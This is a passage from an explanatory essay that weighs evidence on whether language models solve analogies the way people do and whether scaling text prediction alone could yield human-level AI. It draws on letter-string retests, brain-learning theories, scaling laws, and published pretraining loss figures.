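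Each version of the second experiment had only 14 to 16 people, so a real difference between Claude 3 and people could have gone undetected. But the effect of order in the first experiment was large, and poor counting can't explain it. Musker and colleagues also asked Claude 3, a 2024 model, to reason step by step, but this helped little.

### Retests in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, returned to the scrambled alphabet with five newer models. Each model setting got 1,200 problems, half with steps of one place in the alphabet and half with steps of two. These are the percentages of correct answers:

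| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People averaged 51.5 percent on the two-place problems in the earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models now beat that, and GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, makes almost no mistakes. The best models no longer fail on simple scrambled alphabets. That failure was specific to particular models, so it is wrong to still cite it as a limit of language models in general.

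The effort setting controls how much reasoning GPT-5.4 does before it answers. At low effort it scored 89.3 percent on the one-place problems, about ten points lower than at high effort. The model was the same at both settings, so the difference didn't come from more parameters or training data.

Some weaknesses persist in other models. One task is to find and replace the letter that breaks a sequence. On the two-place version, Kimi-K3 scored 48 percent, GLM-5.3 scored 7 and Qwen3.8 scored 3. DeepSeek's weakest task was sorting letters into order, at 30 percent. Small models can struggle even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model, after two examples of replacing the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, got that letter right only 23.6 percent of the time, though it always got the unchanged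 last letter right.

Models' low scores on repairing and sorting may be partly due to how answers were marked. If "adcbe" changes to "abcde", the rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. For "mjkli", the first rule gives "ijklm" and the second gives "mlkji". Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer. Webb and colleagues examined GPT-4's errors on ten two-place repair problems and found that all ten answers followed some other valid rule. People give such answers too, so a low score on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model found no relation.

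The high scores also warrant caution because Long and colleagues used one scrambled alphabet, and puzzles based on it had been online since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on them. The researchers also didn't retest the list of symbols, the moved blanks, the order of the stories or Musker's rearranged pairs. The 2024 results on those tests may no longer hold, but GPT-5.4's success with letters doesn't prove that.

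### Whose answers set the standard

All these comparisons treat human performance as the standard, but people don't always produce good analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, using word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" The parallelogram rule is the embedding calculation that leads from "king" to "queen", D = B − A + C, which places the four words at the corners of a parallelogram. A rival rule ignores the first pair and picks a word similar to C. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths had earlier found that this simpler rule predicted people's answers better overall, which seemed to count against the parallelogram as a theory of human analogy.

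Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared their roughly 203,000 answers with 26,000 from the people in the earlier study. The models' answers fitted the parallelogram rule better than people's did. Of the 2.2 million words ranked by the rule for each problem, the top 0.1 percent included 86 percent of the models' answers and 78 percent of people's. Ranking the words by similarity to C instead raised those figures to 89 and 84 percent. The parallelogram rule predicted the most likely answers better than similarity did, but it covered the rest less well.

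Another 390 people then rated how well the answers preserved the relation, from 1 to 7. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, though the largest difference was only 0.18 points. The models' advantage was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram more closely than people's did, but not on problems where their answers were more similar to C. So the parallelogram describes what people consider a good analogy better than it describes all the analogies they produce.

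The models did better than people because they gave fewer bad answers, not because their best answers were better. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side, no model did reliably better than people, and two did worse. People's answers varied more, and the open models' settings also kept them from choosing their least likely words.

This is a problem for both sides of the argument about analogy. A theory can describe the relation people were looking for but fail to predict their answers, because people get distracted or can't think of the right word. A model can score above the human average without matching what people do when they answer well. The comparison also depends on which people are tested. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the simplest letter strings than the students in the original experiment, so the same model could score above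 one group and below the other.

The problem remains when people judge the answers, because judges have their own habits. Given "sing is to dirge as cook is to what?", judges preferred "meal" to "feast". Liu and colleagues consider "feast" the closer parallel, because a dirge is a particular kind of song and a feast is a particular kind of meal.

### From scores to processes

A score measures how often a system gets the expected answer, but different processes can produce the same score. Li and Webb's small networks solved the same patterns whether or not they represented roles, and only a change in the test distinguished them. Surface variants can help distinguish processes in larger models. If a model's score collapses when "b" and "u" change places in the alphabet, the model probably wasn't using a general idea of "next". If the score holds up, the model doesn't depend on the familiar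 alphabet, but it may still depend on some other regularity that the variant didn't change.

Failures are ambiguous as well. Psychologists distinguish competence, meaning what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion, so they don't conclude from a tired student's mistakes that the student can't reason. Musker and colleagues point out that researchers often apply this distinction only to models' successes, explaining them away as shortcuts while accepting failures at face value. Applying it to failures too is fairer, but if every failure can be blamed on something other than analogy, no test could show that a model is bad at analogy. A defender should therefore name the other problem in advance and show that removing it removes the failure, as Webb and colleagues tried to do with code.

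Similar patterns of errors seem to be better evidence of a shared process than similar total scores. GPT-3 and the students found many of the same kinds of letter string hard, with a correlation of 0.7. But some puzzles are harder for almost any solver because they need more steps, just as a calculator and a child both take longer over a longer sum even though they work differently. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of objection to a study that found that models wrote more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer. In their view, the correlation doesn't show that models and people reason alike.

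*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) concludes that accuracy can overestimate models' capacity for abstract reasoning when problems come as text and underestimate it when they come as images. A rule that predicts good answers also may not describe how a model finds them. Liu and colleagues found that parallelograms inside four of their models predicted people's ratings much less well than parallelograms in a separate set of word embeddings.

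Behavioural tests are therefore better at showing that two processes differ than that they are the same. The effect of rearranging Musker's word pairs is good evidence that Claude 3 and people solved those puzzles differently, despite their similar scores on the basic version. This counts against claim B for those puzzles but has little bearing on claim C. GPT-4 with code solved about as many of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles as people did, by a method that Webb and colleagues agree people don't use.

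## What brains and human learning show

Another argument for claim C is based on the structure of the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles vision, speech, movement and planning, yet its tissue looks much the same throughout, so all of it may run the same learning process on different input. If so, engineers might get human-level cognition by finding one such process and repeating it many times, without designing each ability separately.

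### One process, repeated

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a version of this argument that also includes claim A. In O'Keefe's *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), a Fortune magazine interview, he describes the neocortex, the part of the cortex that evolved with mammals, as a hierarchy of about 300 million modules. Each module has roughly 100 neurons, runs the same algorithm and learns to recognise a pattern. He thinks humans developed language, art and science because they had more neocortex than their ancestors, and that this increase "made this qualitative leap possible".

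That last step is weak. Humans differ from other apes in more than the size of their neocortex, and once they had language, each generation could start from what the last one knew. More modules may have been necessary for the leap but not sufficient. The number of modules also doesn't explain how each one learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human cortex has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and that dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do.

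The best evidence for a single process comes from cortex that has taken on a new function. Jacob Cannell, the founder of a computing company, collected some of it in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). In one experiment, neuroscientists rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people have learned to navigate by listening to the echoes of clicks, and they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex. Cannell also argues that genes probably build one visual area by repeating a simple pattern, because it contains about 200 million neurons, far too many for genes to specify each connection.

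According to the rival theory, evolved modularity, the mind consists largely of mechanisms that evolved for particular tasks. Its supporters point out that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one area can leave someone unable to recognise faces. Cannell answers that an area may become visual simply because it is closest to the input from the eyes, and that damage destroys whatever an area has learned. Both theories can explain these facts, so the facts do little to decide between them. The ferret experiments are better evidence, because the experimenters changed the input and the cortex changed with it. But the rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex, either because of the surgery or because visual cortex has some built-in advantages.

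In 2025 Cannell's company published *A Decade Later*, which says that progress in AI has validated his essay. That progress shows how much a general learning program can do, but it doesn't show that the cortex uses one.

Byrnes accepts the idea of a uniform cortex, with qualifications. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, he notes that the number of layers varies from three to more than six, and that neuron types and wiring differ systematically between areas. He compares these differences to different settings of one learning program. Cortex varies gradually between the three-layer and six-layer kinds, as variants of the same algorithm might, whereas two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, have no useful intermediate versions.

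Byrnes doesn't think the brain is a blank slate, either. He hypothesizes that its learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate, but that the cortex and some other parts, over 90 percent of the brain by volume, start out useless and become useful only by learning. In his view, the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and supply the drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the learning parts can learn almost anything, while the brainstem and hypothalamus determine what they have to learn. If this is right, copying the cortex's learning process wouldn't be enough to make a mind, because something else has to set its goals. Many scientists reject the hypothesis altogether. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes lists the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, among its opponents.

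### Slow neurons and fast retrieval

Cannell's essay *Analogical Reasoning and Creativity* gives a reason to expect the brain to use matching in particular. Neurons are much slower than transistors, and people can recognise an object in about 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for only 10 to 15 sequential steps. A conventional program could do almost nothing in 15 steps, so the brain has to do a great deal in each one, by running very short programs on very long lists of numbers. Comparing an input with many stored patterns at once is one such program.

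By the same arithmetic, reasoning can take many more steps. At 10 milliseconds a step, someone who spends half a minute on a geometric puzzle has about 3,000 steps. Cannell puts Einstein's work on general relativity at very roughly 10 billion steps, which at that speed is a little over three years of continuous thought. The slowness of neurons is therefore a good argument that quick recognition is a parallel match, but we can infer little from it about how people use 3,000 steps.

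In Cannell's account, the cortex sends a summary of what a person is thinking to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. The hippocampus compresses this summary into a key and looks for a stored memory that fits. If it finds one, it reactivates the parts of the cortex that originally formed the memory. Cannell regards this kind of link between a present thought and an old one as the essence of creative insight. A loose search finds useful associations that a strict one would miss, but most of the associations it produces are bad.

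Experiments support the part about retrieval. In 2002, Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues studied mice that lacked a receptor needed for strengthening connections in CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily to each other. These mice learned the location of a platform hidden under water as well as ordinary mice did, and they remembered it when they could see all four landmarks around the pool. When the experimenters removed three landmarks, ordinary mice still searched in the right place, but the altered mice did much worse. Neuroscientists call recovering a whole memory from part of it "pattern completion", and Hopfield networks do it too.

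But completing a memory is different from being reminded of another situation. The remaining landmark was part of what the mice had learned, whereas the general's story shares little with the tumour problem except the relations between its parts. Pattern completion is therefore consistent with the finding that people often fail to see that such stories are relevant, but it doesn't explain how people map the relations.

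Mapping seems to depend more on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In a 1999 study, James Waltz, Keith Holyoak and colleagues compared patients with damage there to patients with damage at the front of the temporal lobes, near the ears. The prefrontal patients failed badly at problems that required combining several relations, such as putting people in order of height from statements about pairs of them. The temporal patients combined relations normally but did worse on tests of memory and general knowledge. The groups were small, but the result is some evidence against the strong version of claim A, because the patients with better memory were worse at reasoning. It isn't evidence against a uniform cortex, since two areas could learn different jobs through the same learning process.

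### Birds and aeroplanes

Even if Kurzweil and Cannell are right about the brain, it doesn't follow that a machine with some of the same features will think. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *Failure By Analogy* (2008) and an earlier post. Some would-be inventors of the aeroplane copied the flapping wings of birds, and their machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers could explain why their aircraft would fly without mentioning birds. People had high hopes for neural networks because they are parallel and distributed, like the human brain. Yudkowsky asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain, which has neurons too. He thought brains might perform well because of long natural selection, and might consist of neurons only because evolution had no better material.

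We can judge today's networks by their results instead of their likeness to brains. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The proof is valid whether or not Claude works like a brain. This supports Yudkowsky's principle but counts against his pessimism, because the people who built such networks never had the theory of intelligence he thought they would need.

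The inference from brains to machines is itself an analogy, so Gentner's theory applies to it. In the brain, intelligence results from a learning process that runs on a great many similar units and receives a lot of experience. An artificial network has counterparts for the units, their adjustable connections and the experience. If we copy the causal statement to the network, as SME would, we infer that the network will become intelligent too. This analogy is better than one based on both systems looking like webs, because it rests on connected relations.

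However, two of its parts, backpropagation and text prediction, match badly. Nobody knows how the cortex learns, so it is unclear whether anything in it corresponds to backpropagation. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* disputes the common belief that brains couldn't use such a method and points to several longstanding proposals for how they might, but the brain may not use any of them. Predicting text has no obvious counterpart among the drives that the brainstem supplies.

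Yudkowsky holds that an analogy is less likely to work when the things compared are complex and dissimilar, when success requires narrow conditions, and when the person drawing it understands them only superficially. In 2008, the comparison between brains and neural networks had all of these problems. Researchers can now trace what happens inside a network, which makes the comparison more likely to work but also less necessary.

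The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose, much as Goodman argued about similarity. So a likeness between brains and networks could be a good guide to whether a network can learn at all but a poor guide to how much experience it will need.

Some people now draw the analogy in the other direction, from AI to the human mind. *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) quotes Chandra Sripada's suggestion that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles, in which case AI could help explain the mind. That is possible, but success at the same tasks is weak evidence of a shared method, as GPT-4's use of code on the letter puzzles showed.

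### How much experience people need

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimated in 2023 that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is usually a bit less than a word, but the model still received more than a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears by 12.

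Games show a similar gap. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that competed with top players of the video game StarCraft II. It couldn't learn the game from scratch, so it first imitated records of human play. It then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself.

Comparing word counts is slightly unfair, because a language model also learns dozens of languages, several kinds of programming and a good deal of law. A better test is to train a network on about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge did this in 2023 with a limit of 100 million words, and the best entries beat models trained on trillions of words. Its tests covered grammar and fairly simple language tasks, so networks evidently don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. But these models knew much less about the world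 than a twelve-year-old does.

Byrnes rejects "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that children learn efficiently because evolution did some of the training, so that a newborn's brain resembles a network that has already learned a lot. The size of the genome partly supports him. Its 3 billion or so letters hold two bits each, about 750 megabytes in all, which is far too little to store a setting for each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. But genes can hold a good learning rule, a wiring plan and some preferences about what to attend to, and these might enormously reduce the data a child needs. In that case, evolution's contribution is less like training text than like the work of the researchers who design networks. The gap between children and networks would then come from a difference in method, and scale alone would not close it.

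Studies of newborns can't easily settle what is innate. Byrnes points out that by three months a baby has had 4 million waking seconds to learn from, and learning may begin in the womb. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out theirs.

Another explanation is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. If the eyes send the brain a megabyte every second, and a child is awake for 16 million seconds a year, a four-year-old has received about 64 trillion bytes. Llama's 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to 60 trillion bytes, so by this count the gap disappears. However, most visual input barely changes from one second to the next, while text is a condensed record of human thought. Children who are blind from birth also learn to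 talk and reason, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes this possible.

### Whether AI needs a brain-like way of learning

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach human level, however much developers enlarge or refine them. He expects a learning method closer to the cortex's to get there instead. He takes the brain as proof that such a method exists, because people invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design that evolved for none of them. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might provide enough computation for the method, even for training. To meet his standard for general intelligence, an AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue, all without human help.

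His main argument concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A typical language model's weights stay fixed once people start using it, so by default it remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the related argument that AI companies train models specifically to use web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need.

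In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns by watching another program:

- The other program learns to play an Atari game. It starts out random and improves over a million steps by changing its weights.
- The transformer trains on records of the program's moves, learning to predict each one.
- The experimenter then freezes the transformer's weights and asks it to continue as the other program would, including getting better.

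Byrnes thinks the transformer could imitate the program at a given level of skill, but not the way it improves. To imitate the improvement, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the program's weights using only its own temporary activity. He thinks language models have the same limitation when they imitate people. They can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar kind of mathematics, but not the process by which Joe learned it.

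One reply is that a model can write notes and read them later. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which developers train a model on text that never mentions linear algebra and then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. A reader has to understand matrices before they can understand later concepts. A person can build up this understanding over weeks as their brain changes, but the model has to work through the textbooks again for every token, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can take. Its notes only give it more text to work through.

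A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that a model that had worked out a concept in its later layers could write an explanation suited to itself, which its early layers could absorb quickly the next time. Further training could reward the model for finding such explanations. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research would require learning as deep as a new branch of mathematics, since models already know most of the field. Byrnes says nobody has tried the experiment with linear algebra, so neither side can cite a result from it.

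Some evidence comes from programming, where models complete tasks that take a person eight hours and seem to involve learning an unfamiliar body of code. Byrnes replies that a model trained on 2 billion lines of code has been trained on as much as a person could read in 100 years of reading day and night. He believes someone who had read that much could do these tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any success. His examples of the company and the textbooks are more useful, because a language model that managed either would prove him wrong.

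Engineers are also trying to let language models change their own weights. Another commenter describes a system from the company Sakana, published in February 2026, in which one network turns a document directly into a small adjustment to a language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. Even if it became as good as human learning, it would be a change of method, so it wouldn't support claim C.

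The search for a new method may not go as Byrnes expects. He compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be simple even though nobody had found it. He also predicted that language models would only be a helpful tool in the search for a new kind of AI, like earlier software. That prediction looks less likely to hold now that a mathematician has proved the hypothesis with a language model. The cortex may also combine many separate tricks rather than depend on one idea, because evolution works through small changes that are mostly useful on their own. Researchers could then find these tricks one at a time and add them to existing models.

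Even if claim C is false and language models need replacing, human-level AI could be only a few years away. Scott Alexander argues for this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one version, something a years old has an a / (a + t) chance of lasting another t years. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of going three more years without an equally important advance is 9 / 12, or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of one by 2029. The rule ignores everything specific to AI. Byrnes's own guess is 5 to 25 years, and the low end of that range is also only a few years away.

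## Whether more scale is enough by itself

Few AI researchers took claim C seriously before 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. Comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-2, comes fairly close to testing scale alone, because GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters but much the same design, and also learned by predicting the next word. GPT-2 could do common language tasks such as summarising a text. GPT-3 could also follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

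The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took the result as evidence for an idea that a few neural network pioneers had held for decades. In their view, intelligence is "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale then out of reach.

Gwern's explanation is that a network learns the easiest method that predicts its data. It can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so at first it memorises. But internet text contains too many sums to store, so the general method eventually becomes the more compact way to predict them. If this is right, more data and a bigger network can turn a system that matches stored cases into one that follows rules.

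Some experiments on trained networks fit this account. Li and Webb's small networks learned to represent roles when they had a large vocabulary or trained for a long time. But the Llama models that Nikankin and colleagues studied were trained on an enormous number of sums and still relied on a collection of rules of thumb.

Gwern's hypothesis is also looser than claim C. It requires simple learning algorithms and a lot of experience, but the experience need not be text and the method can change. Gwern called GPT-3's design obsolete and expected language models to become components of larger systems.

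People often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of claim C. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. For example, the program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode what chess masters know.

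Sutton's lesson is about which kinds of method gain most from computation. It doesn't imply that any particular method, such as predicting text, is enough. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was sceptical of language models because they learn by imitating what people write rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence for the power of scale is how regularly prediction improves as models get larger. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the usual measure, called loss or log-perplexity. To score a model on "I really like chocolate", we take the probability it gave to each token based on the tokens before it, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability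 of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants estimated from several hundred training runs. E is the lowest possible loss, which remains because nobody could predict some parts of the text, such as a phone number that appears for the first time. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

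Increasing the number of parameters tenfold shrinks the second term by a factor of 10^0.34 ≈ 2.19, to about 46 percent of its original size. Another tenfold increase leaves 21 percent, and a third leaves 10 percent. Each step takes about ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less than half as much.

The effect on the total loss is even smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, the floor, at 1.69, A at 406.4 and B at 410.7. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, most of which is the floor. Ten times the parameters would reduce this to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.163, or about 1.89.

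Such a formula gives no sign that growth will suddenly stop helping, and Gwern was impressed that GPT-3 landed on a curve drawn from much smaller models. But the constants describe one training method on one kind of text, and the formula predicts only how loss changes with scale.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns to add, and the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss falls by only about 0.002. If instead it gets slightly better at everyday phrasing, and the probability it gives to each of the other tokens rises from 0.80 to 0.81, its loss falls by about 0.012. Loss therefore improves much more in the second case, even though the model still can't add.

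The relation between scale and performance is harder to predict for tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it will complete 20 independent steps about 1 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will complete all 20 about 82 percent of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability on the whole task.

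Comparisons between models and people also suggest that good prediction doesn't guarantee general competence. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern notes that even the small GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet people are far better at almost everything you would want to use it for. Gwern suggests that people may be better at predicting the more important tokens, but doesn't know how they do it.

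Gwern asked in 2020 how anyone could predict which capabilities would emerge and when, and the problem remains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Seven times faster

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that prediction matters most. In his view, most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he supports this with the losses of OpenAI's own models after pretraining alone, which companies rarely publish. The losses were measured on a sample of the company's code.

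overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. That forecast will be a useful test, although it doesn't specify which abilities.

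Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Scale alone does not easily explain the acceleration. According to a scaling law, if a company enlarges its models at a steady rate, their loss should fall more and more slowly. Either OpenAI suddenly began increasing the size of its training runs much faster, or its methods improved.

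Delayed growth in scale and a backlog of better methods may both have contributed to the sharp bend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw's explanation is right, we can't tell from the loss curve how much each factor contributed.

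The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The test set is small, and newer models train on more code, so they might do better on code without being better in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance about code, since he found that open models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly.

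### Same loss, different abilities

The losses also make it possible to see how much models improved when their loss did not. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Loss before later training | Capability index |
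|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model without the new training for reasoning. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

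Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. Pretraining then improved a great deal in 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR found the capability index did not accelerate as much as the loss did. So neither the loss nor the later training fully explains what a model can do.

### Practice, working and tools

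Developers have made three main additions to text prediction. The most important is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model is therefore trained to succeed at the task rather than to predict what somebody else wrote.

A model that reasons at run time writes out intermediate results before it answers. It does more computation with the same weights, which is how GPT-5.4 gained about ten points on the scrambled alphabet. Tools add abilities that the network itself doesn't need to have, as when GPT-4 used code to find letters in a list.

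None of these gains is a test of claim C in its strict form, because each came from changing the method. A defender can fairly reply that the gains still depend on scale. If a model fails all hundred of its attempts at a proof, there is no success to reinforce, so practice can only start from a predictor that is already good enough to be right occasionally. Raschka similarly says that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, that later training lets it access that knowledge, and that the surrounding software lets it apply it. Today's systems therefore need a large predictor, but claim C is true only if a large predictor is sufficient.

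Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning at about the same time, so it is hard to measure what each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at around that time. Progress did not accelerate on a separate index, which gave models five attempts to submit working code and no tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on that kind of task. If so, the new methods helped most with the kinds of tasks that developers trained the models on.

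The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later. However, the data are sparse and other explanations could fit.

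Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improve for reasons other than better text prediction. Using 19 open models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, he modeled how capability scores depended on a model's release date and its loss before later training. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent of the overall trend of 13.3 points, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. This suggests that about half of the improvement in open models would have been missing if developers had only improved text prediction, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

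### Better methods or more computation

Loss can also fall because of better methods. The physicist Jared Kaplan led the first well-known study of scaling laws for language models in 2020. But in December 2026, as Anthropic's chief science officer, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, though that limit is still roughly 300 times what GPT-3 took.

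backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there notes that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models having used more. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with one thirty-sixth of the computation.

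Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two sources of such gains. They trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The datasets had grown, but their makers had also become much better at filtering out bad text, and better filtering isn't scale in the sense of claim C. Together, the newer datasets and recipes made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year. This rate is far below the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but it covers only small models and leaves out later training.

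Patel and Han caution that the recipes still mattered, mainly because they made large training runs possible. Without them, the calculations become unstable or the machines run out of memory as models grow. A developer who had kept the 2019 recipe and only bought more chips would probably have been unable to keep scaling, so past scaling depended partly on new methods.

Scale and algorithmic improvements are also hard to separate because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company adopts the design while scaling up between those sizes, the extra benefit comes from both changes together. Any estimate of the share of progress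 due to scale therefore depends on how one chooses to divide that benefit.

### Objections to scale alone

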